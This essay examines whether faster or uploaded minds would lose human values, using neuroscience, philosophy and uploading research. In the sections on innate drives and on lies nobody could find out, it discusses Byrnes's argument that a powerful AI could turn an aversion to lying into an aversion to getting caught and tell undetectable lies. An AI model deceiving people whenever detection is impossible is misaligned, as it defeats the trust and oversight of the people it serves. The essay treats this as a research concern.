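The ventromedial prefrontal cortex lies low behind the forehead, near the midline. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient, EVR, who had lost much of this region in surgery. For eight years he had been unable to meet his responsibilities at home or at work, but he scored so well on intelligence tests that people thought he was faking. Researchers in the 1970s coined the word "pseudopsychopathy" for earlier patients like him, whose characters had changed but who showed little or no loss of intellect on standard tests (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017).

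*Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) tested whether such damage changes moral judgement by comparing six patients who had it with 12 people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. The six patients' IQs ranged from 84 to 143 and averaged 106, against a population average of 100. Two had poor memories, and a third did badly on tests of flexibility and self-control. All six had abnormal bodily responses to emotionally charged pictures. According to interviews and their relatives' reports, five had severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and the sixth had milder losses.

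The participants judged 50 imaginary situations. Thirteen were up-close sacrificial dilemmas, such as one in which a parent can save a group of people only by smothering a baby. In all 13, the patients approved of the harm more often than the other groups did. Their odds of approving were 4.7 times those of healthy people. If a healthy person had a 20% chance of approving of an act, for example, a patient's chance would be about 54%.

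In other situations the patients answered normally. They all rejected abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, and they judged less personal dilemmas, such as diverting a runaway boxcar from five people towards one, much as other people did. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew the rules against harming people and in favour of saving them. When the two rules conflicted, the patients lacked the strong aversion that other people felt to doing the harm themselves.

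These results count against the idea that computational limits alone produce moral rules. The patients had no more computing power than anyone else, and everyone knew from the descriptions what would happen, so there was little to compute. If people refused to smother the baby only because working out the consequences took too much effort, the patients should have refused as often as the others. Instead, they refused less often, which is closer to how Hare's archangel might answer.

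Millidge could reply that limits explain why natural selection produced the aversion. A lesion can show that a part of the brain is necessary now, but not why that part evolved. This reply preserves the claim that the aversion causally depends on limits, but it makes step 2 harder to defend. If an emotional reaction now stops people from smothering the baby, calculating faster would not by itself remove that reaction.

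However, the patients were not simply better calculators. *The role of social cognition in decision making* reports that patients with the same kind of damage reject more unfair offers than other people do in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Someone interested only in the money would accept $2 out of $10. Koenigs and colleagues attribute the refusals to poorly controlled anger. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* adds that such patients judge acts mainly by their outcomes and neglect intentions, for example when someone tries to harm another person and fails. They may also have trouble foreseeing the effects of their actions. An IQ test can miss that kind of deficit, so describing their intelligence as intact is a slight overstatement.

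Nobody knows what Koenigs's patients would have done in a real emergency. A larger experiment by Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024), reported in *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, used real effort and money. It tested 25 patients with ventromedial damage, 15 with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people of similar cognitive ability. On each turn, participants could rest for one credit or squeeze a handle hard for up to ten. The credits went to the participant half the time and to an anonymous stranger the other half.

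The ventromedial patients earned about as much for themselves as the other groups did. For the stranger, they earned 27% less than healthy people and 24% less than patients with damage elsewhere. They could evidently weigh reward against effort when working for themselves, but another person's reward motivated them less. Willingness to help also varied with the exact location of the damage, and was lower when the damage was close to the midline and higher when it was further to the side.

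One study suggests that limits on memory and imagination affect moral judgement. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) gave 50 situations to healthy men and to five men with memory loss caused by damage to the hippocampus, which people also use to imagine scenes. The patients were less likely to approve of harming one person to save others. They showed more emotional arousal and said they had gone by instinct, whereas the healthy men had also pictured the consequences. Weaker memory and imagination seem to have made the patients apply the rule against harm more rigidly. A stronger imagination might therefore loosen the rule, but five patients are very few, and gaining a capacity may not simply reverse the effects of losing it.

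### Innate drives and learned concepts

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, divides the brain into two systems. In his account, the larger one, which includes the cortex, learns nearly everything from experience. The smaller one, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has genetically specified circuits that determine what feels good or bad. For example, they make eating feel good when a person is hungry. Byrnes thinks some of these circuits are social, and that compassion, friendship, spite and the sense of fairness arise from them.

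Nobody's genes contain the idea of a particular friend, so it is hard to see how an innate circuit could respond to learned ideas like that one. Byrnes begins with a simpler case, a brainstem circuit that reacts to anything that moves like a spider. The learning system learns which thoughts accompany that reaction, and eventually the word "spider" is enough to trigger it. In the same way, circuits that react to faces and voices come to respond to the mere thought of a person.

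Byrnes suggests that when you think of another person, your brain briefly stops attending to your own bodily sensations. The innate circuits can then treat whatever feeling your brain is simulating as the other person's. Byrnes also proposes a circuit that makes it pleasant to imagine that someone you like is happy, and unpleasant to imagine that someone you hate is happy. This circuit would also make you want to be liked, because it responds most strongly at moments such as eye contact, when the other person is often thinking about you. Byrnes is confident about the division into two systems but calls the proposed social circuits "much more new and speculative".

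On this account, cognitive limits have little to do with whether someone cares about other people. A faster learning system would leave the innate drives as they were, and the woman who promised to help her friend move would still mind letting him down. But an upload that reproduced her cortex perfectly and left out her hypothalamus and brainstem might understand kindness without being moved by it. An upload might also keep some drives and lose others. *Social drives 1*, a follow-up by Byrnes, distinguishes a reward for sympathy from a reward for approval. An upload that kept only the reward for approval would want people's admiration but would not care how they were doing.

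More computing power could still matter indirectly. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), which is about artificial intelligence, Byrnes argues that powerful planning tends to turn an aversion to lying into an aversion to getting caught. Social instincts hold humans back from this. An enhanced person would still have those instincts but might be much better at finding ways to feel liked without being kind.

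In 2023, Millidge gave learning a larger role, arguing that once people have enough food and shelter, their basic drives give them little guidance, so they fall back on their culture's norms. In Millidge's view, values are mainly concepts that people learn through language, and the brain's reward system learns to treat some of them as good and others as bad. Praise and blame, for example, make a child feel good about honesty and bad about cheating. Because the brain represents related concepts in similar ways, these feelings also spread between them, so someone who keeps hearing two political causes praised together may come to support both, even if they have no logical connection.

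This account fits Koenigs's patients well, since they had kept the concepts but lost much of the feeling attached to them. People injured in infancy show that hearing a culture's rules is not enough. Anderson, Bechara and colleagues (1999), in *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage*, studied two adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before they were 16 months old. One had a tumour removed at three months old, and by nine he lacked motivation and had little to do with other people. Both had normal basic cognitive abilities but severely impaired social behaviour, and unlike people injured as adults, they also reasoned poorly about moral questions. This is consistent with Millidge's 2023 account, in which a concept becomes a value only when the brain's reward system attaches a feeling to it.

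If Millidge is right, values could move to other hardware along with the learned connections that encode them. A mind without a human hypothalamus might also acquire them from human culture, if its own reward system attached to the right concepts. But they would never be entirely stable, because new friends and books keep changing a person's associations.

The 2023 account also explains how someone could still refuse to steal after seeing proof that a theft would benefit her, because the idea of stealing would still repel her. An enhanced adult could therefore keep her values even if, as Millidge later suggested, cultures teach them only because calculation is hard. But a society of enhanced people might stop teaching those values to its children.

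### Where empathy comes from

Millidge and Byrnes disagree about how much special machinery empathy needs. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), Millidge argues that empathy arises almost automatically. A brain can't experience the reward for every situation, so it learns to predict rewards by comparing new situations with familiar ones. The brain represents "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" in similar ways, so some of the unpleasantness of the first carries over to the second. Evolution can then strengthen or restrict this basic empathy, for instance by reducing it towards rivals.

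Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains are good at telling similar things apart. Tofu and feta look alike, but an adult who loves one can dislike the other. Any confusion between one's own pleasure and somebody else's should likewise disappear quickly. Suppose a toddler who loves hugs at first expects seeing someone else hugged to give her 50% of the pleasure of being hugged herself. If she feels none and lowers her expectation by a fifth each time, it will fall to about 5% after ten hugs. Byrnes argues that empathy can last only if some evolved mechanism prevents this correction.

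A commenter suggests that childhood could produce concern for one's parents without any special mechanism, because a child whose parents are happy is more likely to be fed. Byrnes answers that people readily give up what they learned as children when their situation changes. Byrnes, for example, was forbidden to drive throughout childhood and started as soon as it was allowed. If concern for parents were learned in the same way, it should fade once people can pay their own rent, but in most people it doesn't. By this reasoning, a learned value lasts only while something keeps rewarding it. If a man who took up walking because he couldn't afford the bus still walks after becoming rich, it is because he enjoys it.

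The disagreement affects what enhancement might do to empathy. If empathy arises because the brain doesn't fully separate its own states from other people's, it partly results from a cognitive limit, and a mind that drew finer distinctions might lose it. Millidge would probably say that any efficient mind represents its own pain and other people's in similar ways, because pain is much the same whoever feels it. If Byrnes is right, finer distinctions wouldn't weaken empathy as long as the evolved mechanism stayed in place.

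### Values and staying alive

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) traces values to the effort of staying alive. Living things constantly rebuild their own parts from food and energy, and they die if this process stops, so some things are good for them and others are bad. A thirsty animal looks for water, whereas a river that is drying up does nothing to refill itself. Natural selection has also given animals ways to detect a danger before it kills them. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry, and an animal that has learned about thorns can avoid a bush without being pricked again. Heylighen thinks human feelings, beliefs and social norms serve the same function over longer periods.

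On this view, vulnerability matters more than slow thinking, as it did in Aristotle's argument about the gods. Heylighen argues mainly against the idea that today's chatbots have goals of their own. He says they have "acquired preferences" but no inherent values, because data centre staff keep them running and they do nothing to maintain themselves. Giving them robot bodies wouldn't change this, since a robot is made of inert parts and needs only to recharge its batteries. Heylighen doesn't insist that only biological organisms can have experiences, but he thinks nobody can yet build a system that maintains itself as an organism does.

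An upload would fall between a chatbot and an organism. Like a chatbot, it would rely on other people for electricity. But Heylighen observes that an upsetting message leaves a chatbot's internal workings unchanged, while an upsetting experience changes a person's hormones, digestion and later reactions. A good emulation would change in these ways too, at least in simulation. It would also inherit the original's fears, including fears of things that could no longer hurt it. A fear can outlast the danger that explains it, since many people are afraid of spiders in countries that have no dangerous ones.

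Self-maintenance explains some values better than others. Hunger and fear follow quite directly from the need to stay alive, but helping a friend move house doesn't. Heylighen holds that natural selection promotes selfishness at the most basic level, so his account needs something like Byrnes's social drives or Millidge's learned concepts to explain concern for other people. He separately argues that no mind could work out what is relevant without values, which bears on whether enhancement could remove them.

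### Does an emulation need a body?

According to *functionalism*, a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, whatever it is made of. A fear of dogs, for example, is a state that dogs cause and that makes a person cross the road. If surgeons replaced one of the person's neurons with a device that responded to every signal in the same way, the rest of the brain would carry on as before. Functionalists conclude that an emulation with the same causal organisation as the whole brain would have the same fears and values.

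Some opponents of uploading argue that a mind depends on more than the brain's wiring. Regular use of cocaine or alcohol can change what a person cares about. An emulation without hormones, a gut or a heartbeat might likewise care about different things than the original person did, and the change might be permanent.

Functionalists can accept all of this. Drugs change people's priorities by changing how their neurons behave, so the brain's chemistry is part of its causal organisation, and an emulation that leaves it out is incomplete. But functionalists deny that the chemicals have to be real. A simulated hormone would be enough if it affected simulated neurons as the real one affects real neurons.

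That leaves the practical problem of how much detail to copy. Optimists point out that a person stays the same when the room warms from 20°C to 21°C, although the change disturbs countless molecules in her body. Her values therefore can't depend on the exact state of every molecule. But her body keeps its internal temperature steady, so the example shows only that she can tolerate changes her body compensates for. She might be much more sensitive to a change in a hormone that her body normally keeps within narrow limits.

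People paralysed from the neck down offer better evidence. They still love their families, and their friends still recognise them as the same people, so human values don't require working legs or sensation from the skin below the neck. But a spinal injury doesn't cut off the brain's blood supply or the vagus nerve, which connects the brain to the heart and gut. No injury has shown what happens to a person's values when the brain loses all these connections but keeps working. Stories of transplant patients acquiring their donors' tastes are anecdotes, and they hardly support the idea that values reside in the transplanted organs.

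A simulated body that sent the right signals would satisfy a functionalist, but perhaps not Heylighen. A simulated stomach could make an upload feel hungry even though going without food would not harm her. Her engineers could make the hunger matter by programming her to shut down after a month without simulated food, but it is hard to believe that this would make her love for her children any more genuine.

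Functionalism gives less reason to expect that modified uploads would keep human values. If values depend on how a mind is organised, then reorganising it can remove them, whatever it is made of. Koenigs's patients had living brains and bodies, yet damage to one brain region had taken away much of their guilt while leaving most of their measured intelligence intact. Editing the corresponding part of an upload might have the same effect without slowing it down.

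## Whether the limits would disappear, and whether values would go with them

Editing an upload's motives could remove its values directly, whether or not its limits changed. The argument from bounded cognition concerns a less obvious danger, that someone who asks only for a faster mind or a better memory could lose some of her values as a side effect. This would happen only if the upgrade removed the limits her values depend on (step 3) and those values then lapsed (step 2).

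### No mind can check everything

Thinking faster helps little with some problems. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, gives the example of a salad bar. Ingredients that taste good separately, such as pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes, can taste horrible together, so the only sure way to find the best salad is to consider every combination. With *n* ingredients there are $2^n - 1$ possible salads. Thirty ingredients make more than a billion, and a customer who could imagine one salad a second would need 34 years to consider them all. At a billion salads a second, 50 ingredients would take 13 days and 60 would take about 37 years. (Stenseke mistakenly gives 37 billion years.) Each new ingredient doubles the number of salads, so a mind that thinks a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more ingredients in the same time.

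Deciding which friends to invite to a party in a small flat is the same kind of problem, since two people you like may hate each other. Many moral decisions are too, because what one act achieves often depends on what else people do. Stenseke examines moral theories based on consequences, rules and virtues, and finds that most of the problems they pose are *intractable*, which roughly means that the work needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible", which would mean that nobody could become Hare's archangel.

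But these results concern the hardest cases and matter most to someone who insists on the best answer. A host can plan a pleasant party without considering a billion guest lists. Similarly, an enhanced mind might get close enough to the archangel to manage without simple rules most of the time.

Physics sets a limit as well. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a computer with energy *E* can perform at most

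$$\frac{2E}{\pi\hbar}$$

operations a second, where $\hbar$ is a tiny constant from quantum physics. A one-kilogram computer that turned all its mass into energy for computing could perform about $5\times10^{50}$ operations a second, at a temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1950 that a game of chess of ordinary length can go in about $10^{120}$ different ways. If Lloyd's computer checked one of these per operation, it would need about $6\times10^{61}$ years. The universe is about $1.4\times10^{10}$ years old.

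A better method would be far faster, though, because many sequences of moves lead to the same position, and chess has only about $5\times10^{44}$ legal positions. If Lloyd's computer worked out each position once and stored the result, it could spend a million operations on each and finish in about a second. It would need trillions of times more memory than a kilogram of matter can hold, but that is a much smaller obstacle than $10^{61}$ years. Rough estimates of the human brain's speed are often around $10^{15}$ operations a second, so although every physical mind has limits, they could be far beyond those of human minds.

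### Knowing what to ignore

A mind also has to decide what to think about. Philosophers call this the *frame problem*, a name that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes gave in 1969 to a narrower puzzle in logic. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a story about a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a bomb. The robot tries to work out everything that will happen if it pulls the battery out on a wagon. The bomb goes off just after the robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. Its designers then build a second robot to ignore irrelevant facts, but the bomb goes off while that robot is listing thousands of facts to ignore.

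Heylighen argues that people escape this problem because they have many values, which narrow their attention to the few things worth considering before they begin to calculate. A mind with only one goal would have to consider everything that might affect that goal. To protect a factory from every threat, for example, it would have to think about termites, then about replacing the wood with metal, then about rust, and so on. EVR, the brain-damaged patient whom Eslinger and Damasio described, had a milder version of this problem. He could spend hours choosing a restaurant, comparing menus and seating plans and driving to each place to see how busy it was. He reasoned well, but he seems to have lost the feelings that let other people stop comparing and choose.

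This is a good reason to think that an enhanced mind would need some sense of what matters, but that sense need not include friendship or honesty. A burglar and a visiting grandmother walking through the same house will each quickly notice what is relevant to them. A mind also doesn't have to care about its shortcuts for their own sake. A chess grandmaster considers only a few moves in each position because she has learned which features tend to matter, but she will give up her queen if that wins the game. A mind with a single goal could learn shortcuts in the same way.

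Heylighen's argument is stronger when applied to someone who already has human values and relies on them to direct her attention. If an upgrade removed those values all at once, she might be as helpless as EVR until she learned something to replace them.

### Other minds improve too

A faster mind could predict a falling stone more easily, but perhaps not other minds that had also become faster. If a trader can foresee that a share price will rise tomorrow, she buys today, which pushes the price up today. Once all traders are that clever, the price already reflects everything they can foresee, and tomorrow's change surprises them as much as before. Similarly, in a penalty kick, a striker who can tell which way the goalkeeper will dive shoots the other way, so good goalkeepers learn to hide which way they will dive. The two could not both predict each other perfectly, because then the striker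 would always score and the goalkeeper would always save.

Friends usually want to be predictable to each other, and promises help with this. But a friend with a faster mind also has more ideas and plans, so there is more to predict even if he hides nothing. Heylighen adds that extra reasoning about people, markets or the weather brings diminishing returns, because reliable information runs out. For example, no system, however intelligent, could tell the police exactly who will commit which crime and when.

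The situation is different if only some people are enhanced. Someone with a much faster mind might predict her unenhanced friends' behavior as easily as a parent predicts that a tired toddler will cry. In simulations by Delton and colleagues, generosity fell when agents could tell more reliably whether they would meet again. So whether enhancement removes the uncertainty that helps keep people generous depends partly on who else is enhanced.

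### Different limits, different shortcuts

Even if every mind stays bounded, a mind with different limits may need different shortcuts. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay about AI, replies to writers who think humans may already be close to the maximum of intelligence. It accepts that no mind can solve every problem, but argues that many human limits are specific to human biology. A larger brain would use more energy and have to fit through the birth canal. Smaller, more tightly packed neurons would probably process complex information better, but ours are already near the size at which they start to fire at random. Software would not have these problems, so an upload could have much wider limits than a brain.

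One of those writers, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, suggests that improving one mental ability tends to weaken others. If Hoel is right, a woman who improved her memory might become less creative, exchanging one limit for another. The essay replies that people who are good at one kind of thinking tend to be good at others. It also suggests that when styles of thinking do conflict, a designed mind could switch between them, which humans can do only clumsily.

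Step 3 could hold even for a mind that still has limits. If the promise-keeper could work out the consequences of breaking this promise to this friend, she wouldn't need a rule, even if chess was still beyond her. Or she might keep using rules but make them far more complicated. Children can learn "keep your promises except in an emergency" because it is short. A mind that could easily remember ten thousand exceptions might follow a rule with that many. It would still be a bounded mind using heuristics, but an ordinary person might not recognise its rules as a form of honesty.

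Many bounded agents lack human values. Octopuses have limited cognition, and most live alone. Companies have limited information, and they follow rules, guard their reputations and honour contracts, but they presumably feel no affection for their suppliers. A commenter on Millidge's talk uses companies to make this point, and adds that a world containing only companies would be dead. Another commenter suggests that intelligent, social animals could have evolved social instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Cognitive limits may explain why a social species needs some rules of cooperation, but they don't explain why humans have their particular affections.

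### Habits that people drop

Step 2 requires that a value disappear when the limit behind it does. In the comment on Millidge's talk that separates real friends from allies of convenience, the commenter, apparently Steven Byrnes, argues that Millidge confuses the distinction between intrinsic and instrumental value with the distinction between acting on an earlier conclusion and working it out afresh. A man who decided years ago that being friendly to colleagues was good for his career may now do it without thinking, but he still doesn't value it for its own sake.

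The comment argues that people drop habits like this easily, whereas evolved motives are far more robust. The commenter used one kind of appointment calendar for five years, then switched when someone recommended another. People who put on high heels soon abandon a way of walking they have used for decades. The comment concludes that a man who is friendly out of habit may take a while to notice that betraying his colleagues has become worthwhile, but will betray them only slightly later than a man who calculates every time.

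If that is right, it raises a difficulty for Millidge's account of values. People of ordinary intelligence can notice when a shortcut has stopped being useful. If loyalty to friends were only a shortcut, we would expect people to abandon friends who became too ill or too poor to do anything for them. Some people do, but many keep visiting such friends for years.

Psychologists often use "habit" in a narrower sense, for behaviour that continues even when its result is no longer worth having. As Miller, Ludvig and colleagues explain, experimenters usually count an action as goal-directed if an animal changes it when it stops producing the reward or the animal stops wanting the reward, and as habitual if the animal doesn't. In a 2011 experiment by David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues, people who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much when it was a week old as when it was fresh,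 though they didn't like the stale popcorn. When they had to eat with their non-dominant hand, they ate less of the stale popcorn.

A habit can outlast its usefulness as long as nothing makes the person pay attention to it. Habit therefore does little to protect a value from enhancement, because someone with more attention to spare would notice more of what she was doing.

### Values that outlive their origins

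The comment leaves out things that people learn to value for their own sake. In 1937 the American psychologist Gordon Allport described these as cases of *functional autonomy*, in which a motive becomes independent of the need that first produced it. A man who goes to sea to earn a living may come to love it, and still long for it after he has become a wealthy banker. A good craftsman may keep taking care over his work even when neither his income nor anyone's praise depends on it.

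Critics complained that Allport had named this process without explaining it. The banker may miss the excitement or the company, in which case something still rewards his love of the sea. That is close to Byrnes's view that a learned value lasts only while something keeps rewarding it. But even if the critics are right, enhancement can leave these rewards in place. A better memory won't take away the salt air and the company if those are why the banker loves the sea, and the promise-keeper can still enjoy her friends' gratitude when she thinks faster.

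Even if honesty began as a substitute for calculation, it could still be valuable to an enhanced mind for other reasons. To conclude from its origin alone that it is worthless would be to commit the *genetic fallacy*, which is judging something by its origin instead of its present merits. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are a poor guide to chemistry, but chemists have since found excellent evidence for the ring.

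### Protecting one's present aims

A person who chooses an upgrade judges it by what she cares about now. Yudkowsky gives the example of offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse, because he doesn't want people to die and can see that the pill would lead him to kill. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that goal-directed systems in general would tend to protect their goals for this reason.

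Suppose the promise-keeper counts her friend's good equally with her own. She knows that she will later have to choose between an outing worth 5 to each of them and one worth 7 to her and nothing to him. By her present aims, the first is worth 10 and the second 7. She will choose the first if her aims stay the same and the second if an upgrade makes her selfish, so her present aims give her a reason to refuse that upgrade. Her selfish later self would rate the shared outing at only 5 and be glad that she had changed, but she has to decide before that self exists.

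There are exceptions. A man who is ashamed of his jealousy may want to lose it. A selfish man might even want to become loyal so that others would trust him, since in Hoffman and colleagues' envelope game people trust only a partner who doesn't look for chances to betray them. People also can't refuse a change they don't foresee, and a series of small upgrades could alter someone's values without any single upgrade seeming important. But a person who knows that an upgrade would end her concern for her friends has a reason to ask for a different upgrade. Proponents of step 2 would have to show that no upgrade could give her the speed without ending that concern.

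### When nobody could ever find out

Robust motives can still lead to different behaviour in a more powerful mind. Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, presents this worry about a future AI with humanlike social drives as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist draws on Byrnes's own experience. When tempted to say something dishonest, Byrnes tends to imagine being caught and feeling ashamed, but only because being caught seems at least slightly possible. A powerful enough mind could find lies that nobody could ever discover, and it would then stop imagining being caught.

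The optimist replies that people also take pride in being honest, and can care how they would look to someone who will never see them. Some people, for example, try to live in a way that a favourite cartoon character would admire, and they can't deceive the character because it doesn't exist. The pessimist answers that this kind of pride probably needs occasional support from real people, since those who are isolated or have unchecked power over others often behave badly. The optimist points to Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for three decades and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble.

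Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether the problem is real. One politician is weak evidence, especially since Lee had to win elections and deal with other governments. The pessimist could be right even if the enhanced person kept all her motives. She would dislike being ashamed as much as ever but would no longer be in situations where she expected it. How much of her honesty survived would then depend on how much of it came from pride or concern for other people, and she might not know that until she could lie without risk.

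### Learning where a value came from

Reflection could also undermine a value. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a man who discovers that he believes Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo only because someone once slipped him a pill that produces that belief. The belief happens to be true, but he should stop trusting it until he finds some evidence. In 2011 the philosopher Guy Kahane set out the general form of such *debunking arguments*:

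1. A certain process explains why a person believes something.
2. That process doesn't track the truth about the matter.
3. So the person's belief is unjustified.

This isn't the genetic fallacy as long as the person has no other support for the belief.

Sharon Street applied this kind of reasoning to values in "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006). Realists hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone's attitudes are. But natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Parents who cared for their children, for example, left more descendants. Realists have to explain how that influence is related to the independent truth about value. If it is unrelated, people would need a lot of luck to end up valuing the right things. If selection favoured ancestors who could perceive the truth about value, realists need to explain how perceiving it helped them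 survive and reproduce. Street thinks a simpler explanation is that caring for children spread because it helped children survive, whether or not it was good in the realist's sense.

The philosopher David Enoch replies that survival is at least somewhat good. If so, values that help people survive will tend to be roughly right, even though natural selection didn't favor them for being right. Street would ask how anyone can know that survival is good without relying on the values in dispute.

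Street rejects realism and keeps the values. On that view, friendship matters because people care about it, so there is no independent truth that evolution could have led them away from. An enhanced woman who agreed with Street could read a full account of how human affection evolved and go on loving her friends. She would have more difficulty if she had thought that friendship mattered whether or not anyone cared about it, and could find no reason to think so apart from her evolved affection.

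Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer use debunking more selectively. In a 2012 article they argue that evolution easily explains why people favour themselves, their relatives and their friends, and that this is a reason to distrust those preferences. Equal concern for strangers doesn't help anyone leave more descendants, so they think it is more likely to come from reason. If they are right, a clearer thinker might stop favouring her friends because she had become more impartial, like Hare's archangel. But evolution also explains why people think pain is bad, as Kahane points out, and equal concern for everyone's suffering relies on that belief.

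Most people who learn the evolutionary explanation of parental love go on loving their children, perhaps partly because they can't do otherwise. A man who decides that his jealousy is a useless relic usually keeps feeling it, whereas an upload that could edit its own motives could delete the feeling immediately. It could also accept a bad argument against friendship and delete its desire for friends before it had time to find the mistake. Reflection is therefore more dangerous to the values of someone who can edit their motives than to the values of people today.

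### When selection does the work

A value could also disappear without anyone giving it up. Suppose half of a population of enhanced minds make time for friends, and their numbers grow 1% more slowly each year than everyone else's. After 500 years they would be less than 1% of the population, even if none of them had stopped valuing friendship. If friendship gave them a 1% advantage instead, the share of minds without friends would shrink at the same rate.

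Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, asks whether good values have built-in disadvantages of this kind. The most worrying competitors are what Carlsmith calls locusts, beings that care only about seizing and using up resources as fast as possible. One reader replies that there is around an 80% chance that territory in space will be easier to defend than to take. If so, slower-growing minds could keep what they had, and their values would survive even if locusts took most of the unclaimed territory. The figure is a guess, but the point behind it is sound, because being outgrown is fatal to a group only if the faster-growing group can take what the slower one needs to live.

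### Friendship after an upgrade

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says philosophers tend to understand friendship as mutual love that both people acknowledge, together with significant interaction. Suppose the promise-keeper has her upgrade and her friend doesn't. She can now think a thousand times faster and remembers every conversation they have had.

She still can't work out everything that might happen to either of them, and she could need his help one day. But she sees much further ahead than he does and needs fewer things that he can give, so step 3 is partly true for her.

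That would end the friendship if she valued it only for what it brought her. Ruby (2024), in *Friendship is transactional, unconditional friendship is insurance*, argues that people make friends because they get something out of it, and remarks that nobody befriends a brick wall. On this account, people value unconditional friendship as a kind of insurance, since anyone might one day have nothing to offer. Suppose each friend has a 5% chance of serious trouble in any year, and that helping takes an effort worth 10 points and does the other person 50 points' worth of good. Before the upgrade, each of them gains on average

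$$0.05\times 50 - 0.05\times 10 = 2$$

points a year. If the upgrade cuts her own risk to 0.5%, her side becomes 0.25 − 0.5, a loss of a quarter of a point a year. But the upgrade may also make helping easier. If helping him now takes an effort worth only 2 points, she loses 0.1 a year in effort, gains 0.25 in protection, and is slightly better off staying.

If a woman kept accounts of her friendship, she would have to redo this sum after every upgrade. But Ruby thinks people form unconditional attachments by instinct, because evolution favoured those who did. If so, the sum explains why the instinct evolved, but the woman visits her friend in hospital because she loves him, and she would still have that reason if an upgrade changed the numbers. Ruby's explanation of how friendship arose can therefore be entirely correct without supporting step 2.

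Her love might need other motives to keep it in check. Byrnes argues that sympathy alone would lead a sufficiently powerful mind to pursue other people's pleasure ruthlessly, perhaps by strapping them to tables and giving them heroin. Ordinary people rarely have the power to do this to their friends. In Byrnes's account, they also want their friends' approval, which leads them to respect what their friends want. If the upgrade greatly increased her power, her respect for his wishes would matter more than it does now. An upgrade that left her sympathy intact but weakened her wish for his approval would be dangerous to him, even though she would still sincerely want him to be happy.

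The friendship is most likely to suffer in the time they spend together. People enjoy their friends partly because they can't predict everything a friend will say. If she could finish all his sentences, an evening with him might become dull, and she might start to visit out of kindness. She could still love him, help him move house, and value friendship enough to look for it among people with the same upgrade. He would have lost much of what he had with her, even though she still valued friendship.

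## What an uploaded copy would keep and lose

Suppose a laboratory scans the promise-keeper's brain on Wednesday instead of upgrading it, and a computer runs an exact emulation at ordinary human speed. The upload remembers promising on Monday to help her friend move. She forgets names as easily as before, loses her train of thought when the phone rings, and still can't work out everything that would follow from letting him down. In *The Age of Em*, a talk based on a book about a society of uploads, the economist Robin Hanson remarks that someone would have to convince a new emulation that it was an emulation, because it would remember being human a moment earlier.

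A faithful upload keeps all the cognitive limits of the original mind, so step 3 of the argument is false of it. If an upload lost some of the person's values anyway, the cause would have to be something else, such as a copying error, the lack of a body, or what people did with the upload afterwards.

Nobody is close to making such a copy. The largest complete wiring diagram of a brain is a male fruit fly's, and mapping its 166,700 neurons took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). At that rate, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take 23 million years of labour. But software is taking over more of the work, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human emulation as "likely a few decades away".

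A computer could also imitate a person without copying her brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which behaves like the original because the same internal causes are at work, from a simulation, which only has to match the behaviour. One of its examples of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can write in her style, but if somebody asks about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, it will probably make one up. It would have the same trouble with her values. A diary may show that she kept her promises but not whether she did it for her friends or for her reputation, so the model would have to guess what she would do if nobody could find out.

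Some projects that sound like uploading don't meet this definition. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Even if the plan works, the result will be closer to a simulation than to an upload.

Whether the upload would be the same person is a separate question from whether she would have the same values. The philosopher Eric Olson holds that each of us is a biological organism, so nobody could move to a computer, and the upload would be somebody new. David Chalmers, in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010), leaves open whether a person survives if the scan destroys her brain. But even if Olson is right, the new person would love the promise-keeper's friends. On Olson's view, a man with severe dementia is still the same man because he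 is the same organism, even if he no longer cares about anything he used to care about.

### Running faster

The simplest change is to run the emulation on more processors. Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show that a typical upload would run at roughly a thousand times human speed. That speed removes a real limit, the shortage of thinking time. On Friday night, the promise-keeper could do what feels like a month of thinking about the party in about 43 minutes.

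But she would still think ordinary human thoughts, and her memories would fade at the same rate per hour of experience as they do now. The five days her friend waits, from Monday to Saturday, would last almost 14 years for her. By the time the removal van arrived, she might hardly remember the promise. She would have more time to calculate before acting but also much more time to forget, so keeping her word would take more loyalty than it did before.

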